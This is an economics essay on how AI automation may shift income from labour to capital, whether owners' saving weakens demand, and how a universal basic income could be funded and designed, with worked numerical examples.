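In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel infer a zero labour share directly from easy substitution between capital and labour. That outcome requires either that people have no advantage left in any task, or that capital grows without limit relative to labour. For capital to grow that way, its return must stay permanently above the return savers demand, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation, however much capital accumulates. If land, energy or anything else becomes scarce, the return on capital eventually falls below that level and accumulation stops. Capital's share might then rise to 50, 60 or 70 per cent and stay there.

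Albrecht also points out that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and its owner could earn 5 per cent elsewhere. If the robot loses its value evenly over ten years, it has to bring in about $15,000 in its first year to be worth buying. If a better model makes it worthless in two years, that figure rises to about $55,000. So the progress that lets machines replace workers also raises the income a machine must earn to be worth buying. But Albrecht accepts that robots could make robots cheaper to build, which would lower the required income, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

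A labour share of exactly zero is an extreme case, but economists can derive it from fairly general assumptions. *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor* (2021) gives conditions under which labour's share tends to zero even though people can retrain and move between industries. The conditions include a form of self-replication in production, which is essentially what Trammell and Patel mean by robots that build robots. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether real machines will ever build more machines without running into shortages.

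Albrecht's objection is also stronger as a defence of wages than as an answer to the worry about wealth. With a capital share of 70 per cent, the top of his range, the ten still end up with 94.8 per cent of the capital if they save 40 per cent of their income and everyone else saves 5 per cent. If they save only 10 per cent, they end up with 65.9 per cent, down from the 80 per cent they started with. Unless labour's share falls to zero, the difference in saving rates matters at least as much as how far that share falls.

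In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the conclusion "basic math" if people keep control of AI systems, remain the owners of capital and continue to respect one another's property on any scale. Mowshowitz doubts all three conditions. *Dos Capital* argues that if AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with the capital themselves. It also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that such capable machines would still obey the property laws of 2025. These doubts make the prediction less certain, but most of the alternatives Mowshowitz describes are worse for people without capital.

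According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tom Holden replies that inequality matters in consumption, not ownership. People who save most of their income consume little of it. In the hundred-person economy after automation, with saving rates of 40 and 5 per cent, the ten eventually own 89 per cent of the capital and receive 49 per cent of income, but account for only 38 per cent of consumption. Anyone who cares only about living standards can therefore worry much less than the wealth figures suggest. Mowshowitz largely agrees, but thinks people are often right to fear great wealth because it brings power, and owners can use a fortune to influence elections or buy newspapers without spending it on consumption.

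## Whether owners' saving weakens demand

If owners consume little, they may leave more for everyone else, but firms also need buyers for what they produce. In the hundred-person economy, where owners save 40 per cent of their income and everyone else saves 5 per cent, automation raises output from 100 to 120 and household consumption from 81.7 to 95.1. The output that households don't buy therefore grows from 18.3 to 24.9.

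With no government and no foreign trade, only investment can absorb that remainder. Firms sell everything if they raise investment by 36 per cent, from 18.3 to 24.9. If they keep it at 18.3, unsold goods pile up, firms cut production, and incomes fall until people save only 18.3 in total. People now save 20.75 per cent of income on average, so output has to fall to 88 if the ten still receive 45 per cent of it. That is less than the economy produced before automation, even though it could now produce 120. So whether demand falls short depends on what happens to the saving, particularly whether anyone borrows it to invest or consume.

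### Citrini's scenario and the replies to it

The best-known recent version of the claim is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), a fictional memo from June 2028 in which American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and share prices are 38 per cent below their peak. CitriniResearch, an investment research firm, called it a scenario and not a prediction. Investors still took it seriously, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly attributed a fall in the market to the memo.

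In the scenario, AI agents replace office workers, which raises profits and lowers wages. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Companies that sell to people like her lose sales, so they buy more AI to cut costs and lay off more workers. Weak sales don't slow their spending on AI, because it replaces a larger expense. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The labour share drops by ten points in four years, about as much as it has actually fallen since 2000. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy, because machines don't buy things.

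The machines' owners, however, still buy things. The company in the example saves $15 million, which it either keeps as profit or passes on to customers through lower prices. If it keeps the money as profit, the owners can consume it, invest it or lend it.

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Its most forceful argument is that, as a matter of accounting, output cannot surge while total demand collapses, because someone buys every dollar of measured output, whether for consumption, investment, government use or export. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP" taken literally, but it doesn't rule out a slump, because output can fall to match demand. In the hundred-person economy, the accounts balance at an output of 88 as well as at 120. Citrini's memo also has real GDP shrinking by 2027, which is consistent with the accounting.

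Lower prices are a better reply to the concern that owners' saving weakens demand. In the tax-return example with competing firms, clients had $50 more to spend and owners had no extra profit to save. The more of their cost savings firms pass on to customers, the less it matters how much owners save. But debts limit how much this helps. If prices and someone's pay both fall by a fifth, they can buy as much as before but still owe the same mortgage.

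Citadel Securities also points out that owners spend some of their profits, and that wider use of AI would push up the cost of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. It concludes that a lasting shortfall in demand would require rapid adoption, near-total replacement of workers, hardly any investment, no response from governments and unlimited computing power. Not all of these conditions seem necessary. In the hundred-person economy, labour still gets half of all income, and demand falls short simply because investment doesn't rise.

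A historical argument also favours Citrini's side. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British wages stagnated while output per head grew. This is a good precedent for income shifting to capital but a poor one for a collapse in demand, since someone was buying the growing output throughout.

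### How far interest rates can fall

Central banks try to prevent this kind of slump by cutting interest rates. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, a lower rate makes more investment projects worthwhile and encourages households to borrow. Citrini's memo dismisses rate cuts because they can't stop an AI agent from doing a product manager's work for $200 a month. Rate cuts won't restore the product manager's salary, but they can lead other people to spend more, which is enough to sell the output.

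The natural rate of interest is the inflation-adjusted rate at which the economy produces as much as it sustainably can and inflation is stable. A central bank can't push its own rate much below zero because people would hold cash instead. If inflation is 2 per cent, the lowest rate after inflation is about −2 per cent. If the natural rate falls below that, rate cuts alone can't restore demand.

Liberty Street Economics' *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), by Sophia Cho and John Williams of the New York Fed, estimates that the American natural rate was between 2.5 and 4 per cent from 1970 to 2000 and has recently been about 1 per cent. The labour share fell over the same period. Cho and Williams connect the two with a simple equation, in which the constant stands for everything else:

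log of trend labour share = 0.044 × natural rate + constant

When the natural rate is one percentage point higher, the trend labour share is about 2.5 points higher. The actual labour share moves towards this trend, closing half of any gap in about nine months. The relationship remains when Cho and Williams add a time trend or leave out the years after 2005, so it probably reflects more than the fact that both series happened to fall.

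One would expect this if income had moved to people who save more of it, since extra saving lowers the natural rate. But the equation predicts the labour share from the natural rate, not the reverse, and Cho and Williams warn against inferring causation from the correlation. Slower productivity growth and longer lives could have lowered both. If the labour share did drive the natural rate, and the relationship were equally strong in that direction, another five-point fall in the labour share would lower the natural rate by about two points, to −1 per cent. With inflation at 2 per cent, the Federal Reserve could match that by setting its rate at 1 per cent, but it would then have little room to cut it in a recession.

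AI could also raise the natural rate by making the economy grow faster or giving firms a great deal to invest in. Either effect would leave central banks more room to cut interest rates.

### Saving that becomes other people's debt

Extra saving can also support demand without financing any investment, if the owners lend it to borrowers who spend it on consumption. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, found that this largely happened in the United States. After 2000, the top 1 per cent's annual saving was higher than in the 1960s and 1970s by about 3 per cent of national income. This measure of saving includes profits that companies retain but excludes rises in asset prices. Net investment did not rise. Instead, the government ran larger deficits and the bottom 90 per cent saved much less.

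Mian and colleagues traced claims through the financial system to find out who had lent to whom. For example, a wealthy person may own shares in a company that keeps cash in a bank, which lends the money to a home buyer. The shareholder then indirectly owns part of a mortgage. Using this method, they found that almost two-thirds of the increase in the top 1 per cent's accumulation of financial assets since the 1980s consisted of claims on household and government debt. Between 1982 and 2007, the bottom 90 per cent's net household debt grew by 39 per cent of a year's national income, and the top 1 per cent financed 30 per cent of that growth. In a February 2026 revision, they summarise the sequence as middle-class borrowing before 2008 and federal borrowing afterwards.

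So other people spent what the owners saved, but they had to keep borrowing to do it. Suppose the ten in the hundred-person economy lend their extra saving to the ninety, who spend it on consumption. Firms sell all 120, but the ninety add 6.6 to their debts every year, a tenth of their income. When they can't or won't borrow any more, demand falls unless the government borrows instead. This lending also concentrates wealth without adding any machines, because the ninety owe whatever the ten gain in loans.

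Government borrowing may have caused some of the saving by the rich. Bianchi, Ceneri and colleagues (2026), in *Fiscal Policy and the Saving Glut of the Rich*, argue that in the 1960s and 1970s inflation paid for much of the government's redistribution by eroding the value of its debt. From the early 1980s, the government instead borrowed against future taxes. High earners, who expected to pay most of those taxes, responded by accumulating more assets. If Bianchi and colleagues are right, part of the glut would have appeared even without a shift of income from wages to profits, and borrowing to fund a universal transfer could add to the saving of the rich.

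### The layoff trap

Firms may also automate more than is good for their own profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry with N identical firms, each of which decides what fraction of its tasks to give to AI. Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30. A firm that replaces the worker saves s, which is $70. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses ℓ, which is $35 of sales:

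s = w − c = 100 − 30 = 70

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × 100 = 35

Here w is the wage, c the cost of AI, λ the fraction of income that workers spend in the industry and η the fraction of lost pay that they recover.

The firm keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/N of the lost sales. If there are ten firms, it loses $3.50 and its rivals lose the other $31.50. What stops it from automating everything is that some tasks are harder to hand over than others. The cost of fitting AI into the next task is kα, where α is the fraction of tasks already automated. A firm that looks after its own profit continues until this cost equals s − ℓ/N. If all the firms acted together, they would stop at s − ℓ:

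α (each firm alone) = (s − ℓ/N)/k

α (all firms together) = (s − ℓ)/k

With very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so firms choose an automation level of 70/k, twice the 35/k that would be best for them jointly. This ratio holds for any k, as long as firms stop short of full automation. The table sets k at $100 and compares each outcome with no automation.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Fall in workers' income | Gain in profit per task |
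|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or all acting together | 35% | 24.5% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 36.8% | $4.59 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 46.6% | $1.16 |
| Very many | 70% | 49% | $0 |

In the last row, workers lose almost half of their income and owners gain nothing, because lost sales and integration costs cancel the whole saving from automation. Firms would automate this much even if they foresaw the result, because each does best by doing so whatever its rivals do. An agreement to automate less would therefore fail unless someone enforced it.

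A universal transfer doesn't change these numbers, because employed and laid-off workers receive the same amount. If everyone gets an extra $20, sales rise by $10 per person. But replacing one more worker still saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35, so the firm makes the same choice. A tax on profits doesn't affect the choice either, since the plan with the highest profit before tax also has the highest profit after it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task fully solves the problem. With ten firms, the right tax is $31.50, which equals the sales that rivals lose.

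Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs do narrow the gap. If wage insurance replaced 60 per cent of lost pay instead of 30, ℓ would fall to $20 and the best joint level of automation would rise from 35 to 50 per cent. With very many firms, actual automation would stay at 70 per cent, so the insurance would make layoffs less harmful to the industry but would not reduce their number.

This is an argument against relying on a universal transfer to slow automation, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say it does not apply to every basic income design. A transfer can still restore demand. In the hundred-person economy, each dollar moved from the ten to the ninety raises consumption by 35 cents, because the ten would have spent 60 cents of it and the ninety spend 95. The extra consumption helps firms if they have unsold goods. If the economy is already producing all it can, the extra consumption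 pushes up prices or takes the place of investment.

### What happens if owners spend too

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend a fixed fraction. If fitting AI into tasks costs nothing, automation stops reducing sales once this fraction reaches ℓ/s, which is 50 per cent in the example. This threshold equals the fraction that workers spend, because the owner gains the $70 that the worker loses.

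With integration costs, spending by owners makes little difference. If owners spend half of their profits in the industry, ten competing firms automate 63.6 per cent of tasks instead of 66.5, while the best joint level is still 35 per cent. Integration costs take almost half of the gross saving, and the model assumes that none of that money is spent in the industry. In reality, it pays engineers and consultants, and if they also spent half of it in the industry, total sales would not fall.

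This is the main weakness of the model as an account of a whole economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that studying one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. But other industries also gain customers among owners, engineers and AI developers. In the basic version of the model, the industry also makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates, and the price falls until they all sell, so firms take in less money. The model is therefore better at explaining why competition can wipe out the profits from automation than at explaining a general slump.

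Owners probably consume less than half of their extra profits. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* estimates that they consume about 1.6 cents more for each extra dollar of AI profits, but that dollar is share value, not yearly profit. If investors value a company at twenty times its profits, a lasting $1 rise in yearly profit adds $20 to its value. Assuming the 1.6 cents is a yearly figure, owners would then consume about 32 cents more a year, which is well above zero but below 50 cents. Since investment is also demand, whether owners' saving weakens demand again depends on what happens to the profits they don't consume.

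Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest checking for the trap by looking for profits that fall while firms lay off many workers, because ordinary cost-cutting should raise profits. American corporate profits have been growing, so there is no sign of the trap in the economy as a whole. They describe the trap as a vulnerability, not a crisis that has already begun.

### Who does the spending

Estimates of the top tenth of earners' share of US consumer spending differ by a factor of two. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics puts it at 49.2 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey puts it at only 22.9 per cent in 2024, slightly less than in 2014, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). For the top fifth, Zandi's average for the 2020s is 57.2 per cent and the survey's figure is 38.3 per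 cent. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026) also puts the top fifth's share at about 40 per cent and finds it has been stable for 25 years.

The Minneapolis Fed explains that Moody's estimates each income group's saving from data on wealth and counts the rest of the group's income as spending. Because Moody's does not observe spending, any error in its estimate of saving becomes an error in its estimate of spending. Surveys have a different problem, since they tend to undercount the rich.

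Income shares help narrow the range. Advisor Perspectives reports that most estimates put the top tenth's share of income after taxes and benefits between 30 and 37 per cent. If households as a whole save 4 per cent of their income, and neither the top tenth nor everyone else spends more than they receive, the top tenth's share of spending must be between about 27 and 39 per cent. Moody's figure would require the top tenth to spend far more than their income, perhaps by selling assets. The survey figure would require the other nine-tenths to be running up debts or using up savings, which is possible given what Mian and colleagues found.

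Citrini's memo uses a high figure, attributing more than half of all consumer spending to the top tenth, so layoffs among well-paid office workers do great damage in its scenario. But if rich people spend that much, they can't also be saving most of their income, so owners' saving is less of a worry. If the survey is closer to the truth, owners' saving is a bigger concern and the layoffs would do less damage. Groups defined by total income mix well-paid workers, who might spend most of their salaries, with owners, who might not, so a convincing version of the scenario would have to separate them.

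Zandi warns instead that well-off people's spending depends on rising share prices (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). If so, American owners spend more of their gains than wealthy Norwegians do, and a stock market crash would threaten demand more than owners' saving does.

### Saving and investment in 2026

Demand in the United States was adequate for most of 2026. Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in both the second and third quarters, according to TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026). Households saved only 3.8 per cent of their income in September, down from 5.1 per cent a year earlier, according to Mark's *Americans are saving just 3.8% of their income* (2026). Spending then stalled in October, but inflation excluding food and energy was still rising,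 as ActionForex's *US Core PCE Inflation Rises to 3.3% as Real Consumer Spending Stalls* (2026) shows. One would expect that inflation to be falling if demand were too low.

BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) shows that incomes grew too, by 0.7 per cent that month, so the saving rate probably went up. One month is too little to show that households have become thriftier.

The low saving rate leaves out companies' retained profits and combines the saving of the rich with the borrowing of everyone else, so it doesn't show that owners save little. *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) reports that economists warn credit use may be hiding the difference between rich and poor households. That would resemble the pattern before 2008, when people whose incomes lagged behind borrowed to keep up their spending.

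Companies are now investing heavily in AI, which they were not doing in the period that Mian and colleagues studied. Citadel Securities put this investment at $650 billion in early 2026, about 2 per cent of GDP. In the hundred-person economy, investment had to rise by about 2.5 percentage points, from 18.3 to 20.75 per cent of output, to absorb the owners' extra saving. AI investment is therefore roughly large enough to absorb that saving, although some of it replaces other investment and some of the money goes to foreign suppliers.

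Even in Citrini's memo, large technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. Profits spent this way become income for builders, electricians and chipmakers. The risk to demand is greater once construction slows. Companies invest in AI because they expect customers for what it produces, and if they lose that confidence, other spending will have to absorb owners' saving for demand to hold up. The Federal Reserve could encourage such spending by cutting interest rates, but its room to do so is limited. With a natural real rate of about 1 per cent and inflation at the 2 per cent target, it could cut its rate by only about three percentage points from neutral before reaching zero.

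## What an equal payment does to the income distribution

In the hundred-person economy, a universal transfer pays the ten owners as well as the ninety others, so it moves income away from the ten only if they pay more in tax than they receive. The difference is each person's net transfer:

net transfer = b − tx

Here b is the payment, t is the tax rate and x is the amount the person is taxed on, such as wages or capital income. If the tax raises exactly enough to fund the payments, b equals t times the average x. A person therefore gains if their x is below average and loses if it is above average, whatever the tax rate.

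More people gain from an equal payment when a few people own most of what is taxed to fund it. The bottom nine-tenths of American households own about 13 per cent of company shares, so nearly all of them own less than the average household. A flat tax on profits, paid out equally, would leave nearly all of them better off, provided that shareholders bore the tax.

### Absolute gaps and relative gaps

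After automation, each of the ten has an income of 5.4 and each of the ninety has 0.73. If everyone then receives 0.12 from outside the economy, incomes rise to 5.52 and 0.85, and the gap stays at 4.67. But the payment raises the smaller income by a larger percentage, so each of the ten now has 6.5 times as much as each of the ninety, down from 7.4, and the ten's share of all income falls from 45 to 42 per cent. Alaska comes fairly close to this case, since it pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year out of the state's oil revenue.

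If a 20 per cent tax on capital income raises the money instead, each of the ten pays 0.96, each of the ninety pays 0.03, and everyone gets back 0.12. The absolute gap narrows to 3.73, entirely because of the tax. It would narrow by the same amount if the government kept the revenue, but each of the ninety would then be 0.03 poorer than before the tax.

Growiec and colleagues argue that an equal payment is neutral for inequality by itself, because it leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, and conclude that the effect depends on how the payment is funded. An equal payment does not change the absolute gaps between incomes, but their model's measure of inequality divides each income by the average, and by that measure a payment funded from outside reduces inequality.

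### Where the money comes from

Paying everyone 0.12 costs 12, a tenth of output. How far this lowers the income share of a rich group depends on how much of the cost the group bears:

change in top income share = −g(f − n)

In this formula, g is the cost as a fraction of total income, f is the group's share of the cost and n is its share of the population. The table applies the formula to the ten, who start with 45 per cent of income.

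| Source of the 12 | The ten pay | Their net transfer | Their share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% tax on wages | 1.2 | 0 | 45.0% |
| 12.6% tax on consumption | 4.1 | −2.9 | 42.6% |
| 10% tax on all income | 5.4 | −4.2 | 41.5% |
| 20% tax on capital income | 9.6 | −8.4 | 38.0% |
| Cuts to benefits that thirty of the ninety receive | 0 | +1.2 | 46.0% |

The consumption row uses the earlier saving rates of 40 and 5 per cent. The last row assumes that the 45 per cent already takes existing benefits into account.

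The wage tax doesn't change anyone's income here because everyone earns the same wage and gets back what they paid. With unequal wages, the tax would narrow the gap between high and low earners. If the ten earned 30 per cent of wages, it would lower their share of income from 55 to 53 per cent. But someone who lives entirely on dividends would pay no wage tax and still receive the payment.

Wages are also an awkward tax base when automation is moving income away from them. The existing American system has a milder form of this problem, because it taxes capital income more lightly than wages. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) quotes an estimate that, under rapid AI-driven growth, government revenue would rise about twice as much if the labour and capital shares stayed at their 2026 levels instead of shifting towards capital. Dynan, Elmendorf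 and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, reach a similar result for federal debt. In one of their scenarios, all the extra income from AI goes to wealthy owners of capital, which lowers the debt by 49 per cent of GDP after thirty years. If the same households received part of that income as wages, the reduction would be 94 per cent of GDP.

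A consumption tax reaches owners only when they spend. Such taxes usually take a larger fraction of income from the poor than from the rich, but here the payment more than offsets this, since each of the ninety pays 0.09 and receives 0.12. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, everyone consumes the same fraction of their income, so a consumption tax works much like a tax on all income. The table shows that it redistributes less when the rich save more. Growiec and colleagues also report Korinek and Lockwood's argument for relying mainly on consumption taxes while the labour share is falling, partly because these taxes discourage investment less. Relying on them would stop working if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

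The tax on capital income takes the most from the ten because they own 80 per cent of the capital. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. According to Growiec and colleagues, a tax on AI services alone would at first reduce inequality even more than a general tax on capital, because fewer people own AI. In their model, though, AI software eventually becomes so abundant that its share of income falls towards zero and the tax raises almost nothing, while computers and robots stay scarce and keep earning income. Land is easy to tax because nobody can move it abroad, but land and other natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, so even taking all of it would not cover the 10 per cent needed here.

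Replacing existing benefits with an equal payment works in the wrong direction. In the last row of the table, the thirty people who currently receive 0.4 each would lose 0.28 each, while everyone else, including the ten, would gain 0.12 each.

*Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) shows that the United States would face the same problem. Adjusted for household size and excluding health care, transfers averaged $12,600 per person a year in households with elderly members and $8,000 in households with disabled members. Other households received $2,200 if they had children and $500 if they did not. Replacing these transfers with an equal payment would therefore take money from elderly and disabled people and give it to working-age adults, mainly those without children. It would also move money from poor households to better-off ones.

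The cuts would also raise too little money. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion, equal to three-quarters of all federal spending in 2017. If the government kept Social Security pensions, Medicare and Medicaid, abolishing the other main transfer programmes would cover about a fifth of the cost.

### The offsetting tax rate

In the table, the tax on capital income brings the ten back to 38 per cent of income, exactly their share before automation. The reason is that the tax leaves owners with (1 − t)κ₁ of output, where κ₁ is the capital share after automation. The rest of output now reaches people in equal amounts, partly as wages and partly as payments. The ten's share of income is therefore

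top income share = n[1 − (1 − t)κ₁] + s(1 − t)κ₁

This is the original formula for the top income share, with (1 − t)κ₁ in place of κ. The top share returns to its old level when (1 − t)κ₁ equals κ₀, the capital share before automation, so the offsetting tax rate is

t = 1 − κ₀/κ₁

The tax raises a fraction tκ₁ of output, which equals κ₁ − κ₀, so the payments must add up to a share of output equal to the rise in the capital share. In the example, t is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20 per cent, and the payments total 10 per cent of 120, which is 12. The ten's income is a fifth higher than before automation (45.6, up from 38), and so is the ninety's (74.4, up from 62).

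The offsetting rate doesn't depend on how concentrated ownership is, as long as automation leaves ownership unchanged, but it rises quickly with the capital share. If κ rose from 40 to 70 per cent, the rate would be 43 per cent and the payments would equal 30 per cent of output. If all income went to capital, both figures would be 60 per cent.

The payment also has to keep growing. If output doubled to 240 while everyone still got 0.12, a 10 per cent tax would fund it, and the ten's share would rise back to 41.5 per cent. Growiec and colleagues propose tying the payment to total capital income for this reason, and they expect owners to lobby for slower increases.

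Unequal wages lower the rate, because automation then costs the rich some wages of their own. If l is the top group's share of wages, the formula becomes

t = (1 − κ₀/κ₁) × (s − l)/(s − n)

If the ten earn 30 per cent of wages, the rate is 14 per cent instead of 20. It is also 14 per cent for the American top 1 per cent under the earlier assumptions (32.5 per cent of capital and 10 per cent of wages).

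### A rough calculation for the United States

Since early 2000, the labour share of output in the American nonfarm business sector has fallen from 63.9 to 53.0 per cent, so the remaining share has risen from 36.1 to 47.0 per cent. The simpler formula gives an offsetting tax rate of 1 − 36.1/47.0, or 23 per cent. The payments would be 10.9 per cent of the sector's output, or about 8 per cent of GDP, which is nearly $8,000 a year for each American. Employees' share of gross domestic income fell by 8.4 points from 1980 to 2026, which gives a payment of about the same size.

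For comparison, the $12,000 per adult in Hoynes and Rothstein's estimate would have cost roughly 15 per cent of GDP at the time. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), which examines when AI profits could pay for a basic income even if no new jobs appeared, uses a payment of 11 per cent of GDP. A transfer large enough to undo the entire measured shift towards capital since 2000 could therefore still be too small for most people to live on.

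The tax rate is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Offsetting tax rate |
|---|---|
| All non-labour output is taxable, and automation caused the whole fall in the labour share | 23% |
| Depreciation, at 10% of output, is not taxable | 29% |
| The tax reaches only half of non-labour output | 46% |
| All non-labour output is taxable, but automation caused only half of the fall | 12% |

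The second row is more realistic than the first, and leaving out taxes on production would raise the rate further. As for the third row, much capital income already escapes tax. Owners pay no tax on a capital gain until they sell, and their heirs never pay tax on gains from before they inherited. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of households would pay about 15 per cent in federal tax on extra capital income from AI, compared with 25.9 per cent on all their income. The offsetting tax would come on top of that 15 per cent. In the last row, a government that only wanted to offset automation would need a payment about half the size.

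All four rows leave out changes in behaviour. Even if a tax on profits doesn't change automation, as in the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, owners might invest less or move their capital abroad, and recipients might work less. The rows also hold ownership fixed. If the ten eventually owned 88.6 per cent of the capital, as they would in the long run without a tax, the 20 per cent rate would leave them with 41 per cent of income instead of 38.

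### Paying everyone or only some people

A universal transfer gives money to people who are already rich, but this hardly affects the top income share. In the example, the ten receive 1.2 of the 12 that the government pays out. If the government gave that 1.2 to the ninety instead, the ten's share would fall by one more percentage point, to 37 per cent.

An equal payment matters far more to the poorest. But if thirty people shared the 12 instead of a hundred, each would get 0.4 rather than 0.12. Brookings (2019) makes this argument against a universal payment in the United States, where giving every adult $10,000 would cost about $2.5 trillion a year and leave much less for the people who need it most.

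The most common argument for redistribution, that extra income is worth more to people who have less, doesn't by itself support equal payments. Economists often assume that the value of extra income is inversely proportional to the income a person already has. On that assumption, a little extra income is worth 7.4 times as much to one of the ninety as to one of the ten, so moving some from the ten to the ninety would be worthwhile even if 86 per cent of it were lost on the way. That is a very strong case for taxing the ten, at least for anyone willing to add up gains and losses across people. But by the same reasoning, the money should go to the poorest first rather than to everyone equally.

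Universal and income-tested payments differ less once taxes are included. Suppose every adult receives $12,000 and pays a 30 per cent tax on all other income. Someone who earns $20,000 receives $12,000 and pays $6,000, for a net gain of $6,000. Under a negative income tax, the government would pay $12,000 to people with no income and reduce this by 30 cents for every dollar they earned, so it would send that person $6,000. In both systems, people break even at $40,000 and are net payers above that. Hoynes and Rothstein point out that the two are equivalent in accounting terms, although the universal version looks far more expensive because the government pays out money that it takes back from the same people.

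Targeting also has a drawback, because people lose the benefit as they earn more. Hoynes and Rothstein consider a $12,000 payment that shrinks as income rises from the middle of the distribution to the top quarter. This reduction would act like an extra tax on income within that range, of about 27 per cent for single adults and 55 per cent for married couples.

A universal payment is easier to deliver because nobody has to prove that they qualify. According to Hoynes and Rothstein, only about half of eligible families took part in the main American cash welfare programme before 1996, partly because of stigma. Targeting does not always lead to low take-up, since the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages through the tax system, reaches 80 per cent or more of the people who qualify. But the credit excludes people who have no work. The existing system also gives little to working-age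 households without children or disabled members. Even among those with no earnings, the median household received less than $250 a year per person in transfers.

### Insurance against losing a job

People might want a universal transfer even if they don't expect to gain from it on average, because they can't tell whose work firms will automate next. But an equal payment provides little insurance. In the hundred-person economy, a worker who loses a wage of 0.6 gets 0.12, a fifth of the lost wage. The government could instead use the same total of 12 to replace the entire wages of twenty laid-off workers.

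Existing insurance has gaps too. Dynan and colleagues note that workers whose occupation is disappearing may need more than six months to find a new job, and that American unemployment insurance caps benefits and ends them once people find work, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay. An American programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Its authorisation lapsed, and workers laid off after June 2022 can't join. Evidence from the programme suggests that wage insurance raised employment and earnings in the short run.

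A similar programme for AI would have to determine which layoffs AI caused, and Dynan and colleagues expect this to be especially hard because AI affects the whole economy. A universal payment doesn't require this. It also continues if the worker never finds another job, whereas wage insurance pays nothing until they do. The case for a universal payment over targeted insurance is therefore weakest when new jobs keep appearing and grows stronger as job losses become more permanent. Dynan and colleagues list a universal basic income as an option only in their most extreme scenario, in which many people lose their jobs for good and all the gains go to capital.

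Money replaces only part of what people lose with a job. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. Of those surveyed, 39 per cent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 per cent chose a monthly payment to every adult.

### Whether everyone has a claim on the gains

Another tradition holds that people are owed the payment, whereas the arguments from need and insurance treat it as help. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* recounts that Thomas Paine proposed in 1797 giving every citizen a lump sum funded by a tax on inherited land. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public statement with more than 1,000 signatories, applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that the gains should fund an income for everyone because models learned from what people wrote, drew and recorded, and build on publicly funded research.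 James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas in 2026, campaigned for an "AI dividend" on these grounds, telling a crowd, "We want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*).

If the payments are royalties, equal amounts seem odd. Someone who wrote thousands of pages of training data contributed more than someone who wrote none, and many contributors live outside the country that would pay the dividend. Supporters can answer that AI rests mostly on knowledge that nobody alive created, so no one has a better claim to it than anyone else. That argument fits calculus better than photographs taken last year. It would also support sharing the profits from cars and medicines, and paying people in every country. It also doesn't establish how large the common share should be, since investors paid for the chips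 and engineers and risked losing their money.

The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020) thinks the usual argument from automation avoids the question of who is owed what. *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* examines what she calls the "UBI-after-work argument", which holds that automation will make most human work superfluous, that superfluous workers should receive support, and that the gains from automation should therefore fund a basic income. She rejects the first premise. In her example, 100 workers in a shoe factory make 2,000 pairs a day, and robots halve the time each pair takes. The owner could halve the working day at full pay, lay off half the workers or make 4,000 pairs. Each pair earns the same profit in the last two cases, so the owner earns the most by keeping everyone and making more shoes, as long as people will buy them.

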